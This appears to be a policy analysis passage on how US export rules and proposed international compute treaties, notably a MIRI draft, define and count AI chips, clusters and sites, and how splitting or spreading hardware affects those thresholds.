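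The definition did not depend on the type of chip in the machines, so small chips counted fully. Its weak point was the link speed of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, a quarter of the speed of the network card that normally serves one H100. An owner who used slower cards to escape the definition would have hurt training badly with whole H100s, but much less with small machines. If each tenth of an H100 sits in its own machine with a link of exactly 12.5 gigabytes per second, the ten machines have 125 gigabytes per second in total, compared with 50 for a whole H100.

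If all the traffic went over the network, a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 would have a ratio of communication time to computing time of about 1.2 on the small machines and 3.1 on whole H100s with normal network cards. The uncounted cluster would therefore have the better connections. It would need a million network links, which is expensive just to avoid a report, but owners would have a much stronger reason to buy them if a ban used the same definition.

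### Totals for a country or a product

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added up computing power by country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it was meant to regulate the spread of large clusters of advanced chips. BIS limited most countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo to 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that the TPP approved in each licence would count against the destination country's total.

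A country total applies whether or not the chips are linked. Dividing a cluster between buildings or operators therefore doesn't change the total, nor does dividing an accelerator, as long as the pieces are still controlled chips. But the total is a crude way to limit clusters, because it doesn't distinguish one large cluster from many small ones. SIA (2025), the US chip industry's trade association, objected that the quotas applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". Fifty thousand H100s would have used up the allowance whether they were spread over several hundred universities or installed in one very large data centre.

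The rule still allowed purchases to be split among buyers. A company that BIS had approved as a validated end user received its own allowance, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. Small orders were also exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each recipient. Thirty recipients using the full exemption could have imported as much in one year as the country was allowed in three. For a buyer willing to set up front companies, splitting orders among them would have been far simpler than redesigning a chip.

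None of this took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026.

The volume cap in the January 2026 policy for China applies to each product separately. To get case-by-case review, an applicant must show the Bureau of Industry and Security that the total TPP of the product exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to these US customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion.

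BIS identifies a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, so the pieces of a divided accelerator count as a new product and start with an allowance of zero. Launching many versions does not get around the cap, because their combined allowances can never exceed half of American sales. Splitting therefore avoids the cap only if the resulting chips fall below the 3A090 floor.

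The cap also does not limit how many H200s one buyer may combine. Half a million of them have over 600 times the computing power at which BIS, ten months later, began to require licences for remote access.

### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent access abroad to chips it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The new rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier deployments of this kind, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

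The rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers needs a licence if they know the items will be used in a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS decides on applications case by case.

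At about 15,800 TPP each, the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight each. With the B300 it is only about 214 chips, roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

This is well below what leading developers use, but it is still useful. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about 32 million TPP in total, and the company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. At the same efficiency, 760 H800s would take about five months. The limit applies to computing power available at one time, so a customer willing to wait can do a large calculation without exceeding it.

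Splitting an order into smaller shipments does not avoid the rule. If an operator orders 1,000 H100s in ten lots from ten sellers, the rule applies to the data centre where they end up, at least for every seller who knows about it. The rule also applies after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, a licence is needed when an operator that bought its chips for other customers later starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies, even if the current owner took no part in the original export. Chips built into a foreign-made server are also covered, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

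The exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, may be hard to police. These systems do not require a licence, but they can run on the same accelerators as a language model. An inspector who counts chips cannot tell what the chips are used for, so the operator or BIS would have to look at the customer's work.

### What counts as a linked data centre

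An operator could try to stay under the threshold by dividing the customer's chips among several sites. BIS therefore counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that pool computing resources over a network, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked.

Unlike the 2023 order, this test has no minimum link speed, which is an advantage because developers can train a model over slow connections if the sites rarely exchange results. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that eight groups of processors could train a small language model as well as a closely connected cluster while communicating 500 times less. A minimum of 100 gigabits per second could easily miss such an arrangement. Two sites working on one training run share a workload at any link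 speed, and on a natural reading they are linked.

Running a finished model is a harder case. A customer can put a full copy of the model at each of ten sites and send each request to whichever site is free, so the sites never need to communicate. If one operator owns all the sites and distributes the requests, they fit the description fairly well. But the customer could instead rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unrelated operators, and distribute the requests itself. Each operator would then see only its own 700, about 11 million TPP. Even if BIS regards the sites as linked, an operator that doesn't know about the others may lack the knowledge that the rule requires.

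The total also depends on whose use the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up. BIS refers in one passage to data centres that supply "companies" from the listed countries and in another to access for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, they have 15.8 million TPP together, which is over the threshold, but only 1.58 million each. Counting each corporate group separately better fits the rule's purpose of hindering the training of advanced models, but a total for the whole data centre is easier for the operator to calculate and leaves less room for front companies. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for customers from the listed countries from the rest, and names the threshold and the method of adding up as key subjects for comments to BIS.

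### Small chips in the sum

The licence requirement applies to chips under 3A090, computers and boards under 4A090, and products in related entries that meet the same limits, along with associated software and technology. It excludes memory stacks under 3A090.c. If a data centre uses only chips below these limits, exporting its hardware doesn't require a licence under section 744.24, whatever its total TPP.

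If an H100 is split into ten pieces, about 7,600 of those pieces add up to 12 million TPP. An operator in a third country could install 760,000 of them and rent them all to a Chinese company, and the sellers would not need a licence under this section. Selling the same operator a 761st whole H100 would require one.

In a data centre with both kinds of chip, whether the total exceeds the threshold can depend on which chips are counted. For example, if all the chips serve Chinese customers, 600 H100s have about 9.5 million TPP and 2,000 of the small pieces have 3.2 million. The data centre is under the threshold if only controlled chips count. If all chips count, the total is 12.7 million and the H100s need a licence, though the pieces still don't. BIS describes its aim as restricting access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's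 term for AI), which suggests the narrower count. The broader count would be safer, but the operator could still avoid needing a licence by replacing the H100s with more pieces.

The 2022 supercomputer rule includes chips far below the 3A090 thresholds, but only when they go into a machine located in China or another listed country. The November rule applies everywhere but leaves out the small chips. Neither rule covers a Chinese company renting a large number of small chips in a data centre outside the listed countries.

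Nobody currently sells an H100 split into ten pieces, so for now this gap mostly concerns gaming chips. 3A090 does not cover a chip made and marketed for gaming if its TPP is below 4,800, and 4,000 such chips with a TPP of 3,000 each have a combined TPP of 12 million. The poor links between these chips make them unattractive for training large models, but they can run smaller models quite well.

BIS could close the gap by giving section 744.24 the supercomputer rule's broad item list. The threshold would exclude small users, but a large cloud company with Chinese customers would have to include its general-purpose processors in the calculation unless BIS exempted them.

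### The rules compared

| Rule | Counted unit | Quantity added | Linkage condition | Does finer splitting of chips help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, until 2006 | Computer | Operations, discounted for links | Shared memory or data channels, but not ordinary networks | Yes, the discount grows with the number of pieces |
| APP and 4A003 | Computer, or boards meant for one | Weighted 64-bit operations | Shared memory or purpose-built hardware | Not within one computer |
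| Supercomputer definition, 2022 | System within 41,600 cubic feet | 64-bit or 32-bit operations | Must form one system | Hardly |
| Reporting order, 2023 (revoked) | Machines in one data centre | Operations for AI training | Over 100 gigabits per second | Yes, if each small machine has its own slower link |
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Country | TPP of controlled chips | None | Only below the floor of 3A090 |
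| China volume cap, January 2026 | Product | TPP relative to US sales | None | Only below the floor of 3A090 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centre or linked data centres | TPP provided to listed companies | Networked as a unified whole, at any speed | Yes, below the floor of 3A090 |

Rules that count larger units are harder to enforce. A seller can read a chip's TPP from a datasheet, but to apply the November rule it has to know where the chip will run, what else is installed there and who the customers' parent companies are. Much of that can change the week after delivery. BIS has tried to compensate by making operators responsible as well as sellers, and by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. But an operator outside the United States still knows far more about its customers than BIS does, and it earns money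 from each of them.

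## How a compute treaty could define the counted unit

Governments that sign a compute treaty would agree to count the hardware on their own territory and let the other signatories check the count. Negotiators could therefore choose a larger counted unit than one exporting country can verify alone, but they would also face problems that BIS does not.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and monitors the chips capable of them.

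### What changes when both sides make chips

An export rule applies when goods cross a border or change hands. Much of the hardware a treaty would cover would do neither, since SMIC makes dies in China for Huawei to use there. Other chips have been running for years, and no seller will classify them again.

Chip designs also differ between countries, so the choice of unit can favour one side. If a treaty allowed each party 100,000 accelerator packages, a party using Nvidia's B300 could have about 5.6 billion TPP, while one using Huawei's Ascend 950 could have only 0.8 billion. A limit of 10,000 TPP per package would instead favour Huawei's design. It would forbid the B300 but permit the Ascend 950, even though Huawei joins 1,024 Ascend 950s into a system nominally faster than Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

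Neither government would accept the other's datasheets on trust, so inspectors would have to be able to find the unit, count it and estimate its performance themselves.

### The invariance test

A good unit should give the same count when a party divides or merges its hardware without changing what the hardware can do. For example, if a party cuts each of n chips, each with a TPP of T, into k equal pieces that can together do the same work, the count should stay the same.

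| What the treaty counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the largest chip | T | T/k |
| Number of chips | n | k × n |
| Sum of performance | n × T | n × T |

Only the sum passes. A limit on the largest chip rewards splitting, while a limit on the number of chips rewards merging.

Arms control has an example of merging several weapons into one counted unit. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles, and both superpowers stayed within the limit while putting several warheads on each missile. START I, signed in 1991, counted warheads too, allowing each side to deploy at most 6,000 on 1,600 missiles and bombers, according to Scher and colleagues.

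The sum slightly overstates the combined power of small pieces, because the links between them slow them down somewhat. An old US formula for computers overcorrected for this, which made splitting a machine advantageous. Overstatement is easier for a treaty to tolerate than overcorrection, because it gives nobody a reason to split a machine.

Negotiators who define the unit as a sum must also decide which chips to add together. If the limit is 16 chips per cluster, an owner of 30 can comply by keeping 15 in each of two buildings. The effect on what the hardware can do depends on the job. The split would make it much harder to share each layer of a model between all 30 chips, but would hardly affect a service that answers separate requests. A rule that groups chips by the links between them is therefore only partly consistent with the test.

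### Seven candidate units

| Unit | What inspectors measure | Who can check it | What splitting or merging does | Harmless hardware it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | TPP of one die | Foundry or packaging company | Smaller dies lower the count | Large graphics dies |
| Package | TPP of one package | Maker, or a laboratory with a sample | Smaller packages lower it | Powerful gaming cards |
| Board | TPP of everything on one board | Anyone who can open the server | Spreading packages over more boards lowers it | Graphics workstations |
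| Linked set | Sum of TPP over linked chips | Inspectors with access to the network | Splitting chips has no effect, but removing links lowers it | University and film-studio clusters |
| Site | Sum of TPP, or electric power, at one place | Inspectors, and satellites if the site is large | Splitting chips has no effect, but using more sites lowers it | Cloud centres with many small customers |
| National total | Sum of TPP in the country | Inspectors with registers of makers and owners | No effect, unless small chips are exempt | Accelerators for medicine, weather and everything else |
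| Factory output | Wafers or silicon area | Inspectors at the foundry | Smaller dies give more computing power per wafer | Phone and car chips, if inspectors count every wafer |

A die is a poor unit for inspectors because it sits inside a sealed package, which they would have to X-ray or take apart to count the dies. Boards are easy to see, but their owner can change the count with simple hand tools.

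The package is the smallest object that inspectors can handle, photograph and label with a serial number, but its performance is harder to establish. An inspector who looked only at the silicon would overestimate the performance of Nvidia's cut-down H20 more than sixfold. Running a test program can give too low a figure. In the trial of Tenstorrent's chips, one chip reached about 7 per cent of its listed peak, and a party that wanted a low count could deliberately supply bad software. Negotiators could let inspectors estimate performance from the die area and the manufacturing process, unless the party proves that the unused circuits are permanently disabled.

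Verification researchers have begun to define the relevant terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI chip, an accelerator, a server, a cluster and a data centre, each containing the one before. In the paper, an accelerator is the circuit board that carries the chip, though many engineers use the word for the chip itself. A cluster is an interconnected collection of servers, with no minimum size or link speed. These definitions are adequate for describing where inspectors should look, but a legal limit would need numerical thresholds.

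Whole sites are attractive because the largest ones are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how detection weakens as sites get smaller:

- At about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look odd on so small a building. Satellites can usually find it.
- At 1,000, it can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
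- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The satellite evidence comes from a single open study, whose image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, but owners can also hide sites deliberately. If they do, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

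Inspectors could limit a site's power supply instead of its TPP. Splitting a chip cannot lower the power it needs, and the extra links between the pieces raise it. But a power limit would favor more efficient designs. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s, but only enough Huawei CloudMatrix systems to match the arithmetic throughput of about 5,000 H100s.

The main problem in counting a national total is finding all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Errors in the first inventory would limit how precisely a treaty could verify a cap. The treaty would also need a rule for which country's total includes a chip that is located in one country, owned by a company from a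 second and used to serve customers in a third.

### Counting at the factory

Inspectors could avoid much of the searching by counting new hardware at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading accelerators need, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began.

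The obvious quantities to count are wafers and silicon area, since a foundry can misdescribe a chip more easily than it can hide how many wafers it starts. Neither is quite neutral towards splitting. By the usual approximation, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 63 dies of the H100's size or about 790 dies a tenth of that size. The small dies waste less space at the round edge, so the same wafer would give 25 per cent more computing power if every die worked. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre and no repairs, the working dies would be worth about 28 H100s on the wafer of large dies and 73 on the wafer of small ones. Repairs narrow this gap, but a limit on wafers would still encourage a maker to split.

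Silicon area also becomes less useful as a measure over time. Nvidia's A100 had a performance density of about 6.0, while the B300's is about 35, partly because the B300's figure includes 4-bit arithmetic. The same cap on area would therefore allow nearly six times as much TPP with B300s as with A100s.

A cap on memory stacks would discourage splitting, since an H100 split into ten pieces needs twice as many stacks as the whole chip. But the cap would not cover accelerators that use ordinary memory.

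Scher and colleagues combine several of these stages. In their draft, inspectors follow chips and high-bandwidth memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and production stops at any factory where they cannot do this. The coalition's governing council may also cap each year's output of AI chips, so that no party can build up a large stock and then leave. Scher and colleagues do not specify the unit for that cap. If the council capped the number of chips, makers would respond by producing larger ones.

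### The covered chip cluster in the MIRI draft

For hardware already in use, the draft's unit is the covered chip cluster, which Scher and colleagues define as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with more computing capacity or accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Parties must keep these clusters in declared sites that inspectors can visit.

One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. The limits for a cluster are therefore:

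16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP, and

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

Inspectors add up the TPP of every chip. Cutting the chips into pieces does not change this sum, and there is no minimum TPP below which a chip drops out. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The bandwidth between separate computers adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
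- They are networked to perform workloads together, at whatever speed.

Because any one condition is enough, an owner cannot avoid coverage by slowing the network in a building, or by moving the chips to different towns while they still share a training run. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which count as a covered cluster. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips, which is just too few to be covered.

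The memory limit can apply well before the computing limit. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten of them make a covered cluster even though their total TPP is only that of ten H100s. If each tenth of an H100 had a whole 16-gigabyte memory stack, 81 pieces would exceed the memory limit with the computing power of only about eight H100s. This is reasonable because the extra memory lets these machines hold larger models.

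The definition has several gaps that negotiators would need to close:

- **The number format.** For an H100 the two descriptions of the unit agree. For a B300 they do not, because its highest TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic. It counts as about 3.5 H100s by TPP but only about 2.4 by 16-bit speed. The memory limit happens to hide the problem here, since five B300s exceed 1,280 gigabytes anyway, but it would matter for a chip with less memory.
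- **"Any set of AI chips."** Read literally, these words include chips that have nothing to do with each other, and every country would own one enormous cluster. The draft elsewhere lets small unlinked stocks stay unmonitored, so Scher and colleagues must mean something narrower.
- **The same place.** Their example suggests that one building is enough. Graphics processors count as AI chips, and an RTX 4090, a powerful Nvidia gaming card, has about a third of an H100's TPP. A block of flats in which 48 residents owned one would be a covered cluster.
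- **The bandwidth.** The definition adds up the links between computers, so 26 office machines with ordinary 1-gigabit connections would pass 25 gigabits. In their notes, however, Scher and colleagues explain the figure as faster than internet connections outside data centres, which makes sense only for a single link.

The drafters call their numbers best guesses and leave details to annexes. The last two gaps matter most because the draft is meant to spare hobbyists. A requirement of common ownership or control would exempt the block of flats but not a company that divides its own chips.

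### Other proposals and China's draft list

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty and verification proposals and found that only four set numerical limits. Three of those limit processing speed as well as the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring above 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. At 16-bit precision, these thresholds equal about 100 and 10,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's figures are ten times higher than those in *A Narrow Path*. All three proposals use quantities that add up across chips, but their thresholds differ widely.

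In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre also proposes counting use. The custodians of AI hardware would report to a national agency and an international one how much computation it performs, and later the hardware would report directly. The number of operations counted for a job does not depend on how many chips performed them, but it does depend on what counts as one job. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś and colleagues describe "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. They think this would be hard to detect unless the companies share information.

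China has drafted rules on computing clusters, though for a different purpose. In October 2026, its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, to the list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. The public could comment until 15 November. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the proposal does not cover products made with the listed technologies, and that Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences.

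According to 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the cluster entries apply to clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards. A company would need a licence to export the complete plan for a centre of that size or the source code of its management software. The threshold counts cards regardless of their performance, so it fails the invariance test. A designer who doubled the performance of each card could offer the same computing power with 5,000 cards and stay below the threshold.

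Counting cards still makes sense for controlling know-how, because the difficult part is making 10,000 processors work together reliably, however powerful each one is. If Chinese negotiators proposed the same definition for a compute treaty, it would favour whichever side had the most powerful cards.

### The same computing power in 1,000 or 10,000 packages

A party with 16 million TPP could hold it as 1,011 H100s, or as 10,110 packages, each containing a tenth of an H100 and having a TPP of 1,582. The treaty limits in this table are illustrative, except for the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

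| Rule | 1,011 H100s | 10,110 tenths |
|---|---|---|
| No package above 4,800 TPP | Every package breaks the rule | No package breaks it |
| No more than 5,000 packages | Allowed | Twice the limit |
| Monitoring of linked clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, all chips in one building | 63 times the threshold, monitored | The same |
| The same rule, chips in 64 unlinked buildings | Not monitored | Not monitored |
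| National total, all accelerators counted | 16 million TPP | 16 million TPP |
| National total, packages below 1,600 TPP left out | 16 million TPP | Zero |

The rule for a single package and the rule for the number of packages give opposite results for two stocks with the same computing power. The linked-cluster rule gives the same result for both, but it no longer covers either stock if the owner spreads it over 64 buildings with 15.8 H100-equivalents in each. If the owner then used the buildings together for one training run, they would again form a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, but inspectors would first have to discover the shared work.

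A national total is the only rule in the table that neither kind of division affects, but if it excludes packages below 1,600 TPP, splitting accelerators into packages that small lowers the count.

### The minimum size

A treaty has to set some minimum, because no inspectorate can register every phone and games console. Naval treaties suggest that states will build right up to such limits. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships but allowed any number of cruisers up to 10,000 tons, and navies built many cruisers of almost exactly that size. In 1930 the London treaty capped cruisers as well and exempted ships of 600 tons or less. Japan then accepted design compromises to fit the weapons of much larger vessels on torpedo boats just below 600 tons, and one of them capsized in 1934 because it was top-heavy.

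A compute treaty can set its threshold per chip or per cluster. Owners can get under a per-chip threshold by splitting chips into smaller ones, but to get under a per-cluster threshold they must at least keep the pieces apart. The MIRI draft mainly uses a per-cluster threshold. It requires parties to make only a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and a buyer of small pieces could keep each purchase below that amount.

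Scher and colleagues chose 16 for practical reasons. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the training size at which monitoring begins and two years to reach the size the draft bans. The set cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues also expect that chips would be hard to find in groups of fewer than 100, and say the number might have to fall to eight.

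The weakness is that a thousand groups of 16 hold 16,000 H100-equivalents, and each group is lawful if nobody links them or uses them for banned training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would not by itself prevent banned training runs, and recommends adding a memory limit. Scher and colleagues, who credit Rahman with feedback, now include a memory limit in their definition.

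*The Closing Window* (2026) lists further responses. Governments could lower the minimum, which would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies.

A treaty could also prohibit splitting hardware to evade a limit, as American law does for bank deposits. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and dividing a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* draws the same comparison for training runs. Under the MIRI draft, parties may not break up a cluster to bring it below the threshold, or rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. This rule helps when inspectors find that a large cluster has recently disappeared.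 It is less useful against someone who bought small groups of chips from the beginning, because inspectors would have to prove that the purchases were planned to evade the threshold.

A more mechanical remedy would cap the total exempt hardware in each country. Each party might keep up to, say, 5,000 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, in groups of any size below 16. Inspectors would not have to prove that the groups were connected, but they would need a fairly complete sales register. The cap would also have to leave room for universities and small companies.

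### Per-chip units against totals

As with export rules, a maker can comply with a per-chip limit before it sells anything, and inspectors can test a sample without entering a data centre or learning who the customers are. A violation is also simple to prove, because one forbidden chip is enough. An inspector checking a national total would learn little from finding 1,000 permitted chips without knowing about all the others.

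Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for data centres, because distributed training lets many data centres act as one and hidden ones may be hard to find. They recommend monitoring both, with the emphasis on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that monitoring each chip remains workable as the relevant amount of computing power shrinks, while detecting hidden sites does not.

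These are good reasons to register every package, but not to limit the performance of each one. If a register lists every package's serial number, TPP and location, inspectors can calculate the total TPP of a room, a company or a country. Inspectors then count packages, and the limit applies to their total TPP. This keeps most of the practical advantages of per-chip units, but loses the simple proof of a violation and the privacy of data centres.

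One argument for limiting total computing power is that training a model takes a certain number of operations, which many chips can share. A total also treats a country with many weak chips the same as one with a few strong chips. Supporters of per-chip limits can object that a national cap does not distinguish between uses, so it would restrict ten thousand H100s in hospitals, which worry nobody, as much as a training cluster. This is a sound objection to relying on a national cap alone, and it is why the MIRI draft attaches its main duties to linked clusters.

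*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a broader objection by Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing". Mueller argues that governing it as a general capability would therefore require control of all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This objection is weaker against a treaty that counts only accelerators than against one that tries to count every processor, as long as only a few factories can make accelerators. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, which adds factories but does not yet make them hard to find.

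National caps also raise a political problem that linked-cluster limits mostly avoid, because someone must decide each country's share. The Washington treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of the United States or Britain, and Japanese resentment of the ratio contributed to Japan's 1934 decision to leave the treaty. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power a year as Nvidia. A freeze at present levels would look to China like a permanent disadvantage, and an equal cap would require the United States to give up far more than China.

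### What the treaty text could contain

A workable definition could combine provisions from the MIRI draft with repairs to its gaps:

- **A sum without a minimum per package.** The capacity of a cluster is the total TPP of all its accelerators, however small, in a number format that the treaty names. A separate limit applies to the total memory.
- **Links of any speed.** Hardware belongs together if its owner has connected it to work on the same job, wherever the parts are. The treaty should state whether any bandwidth threshold applies to one link or to the sum.
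- **A presumption for chips in one place.** Accelerators under common control at one site count as linked unless the owner shows otherwise. Inspectors then don't have to trace every cable, which an owner could reconnect after they leave. Separate households in one building are exempt.
- **Unassembled parts.** Dies, packages and boards in storage count at the performance of the finished product they could become. The stock of two to three million TSMC dies that Huawei received shows how much a count of finished accelerators could miss.
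- **Defective parts.** Under the MIRI draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and owners may not salvage components without permission. For fresh dies straight from the foundry, which may include many failures, negotiators could apply an agreed yield instead.
- **A ceiling on exempt hardware.** All groups below the monitoring threshold together may not exceed a fixed amount for each party.

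The presumption for co-located chips is likely to cause the most disputes, because a cloud company might have to reveal its network to rebut it. Military data centres would be harder still. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but they admit that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair.

Parties could lower the declaration threshold in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest the option of having parties declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Inspectors would start with the sites they can already find, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them. Under the proposal's main text, parties have 120 days to declare every covered cluster and must then update the register at least every 90 days.

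The numerical thresholds will also need revision. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the cluster threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China can each veto it. The veto protects both countries from a hostile redefinition, but it also lets either one keep open a loophole that benefits it.

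Lowering the threshold can work only for a limited time because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, which is less than a single H100. Their draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is much more controversial than counting chips.
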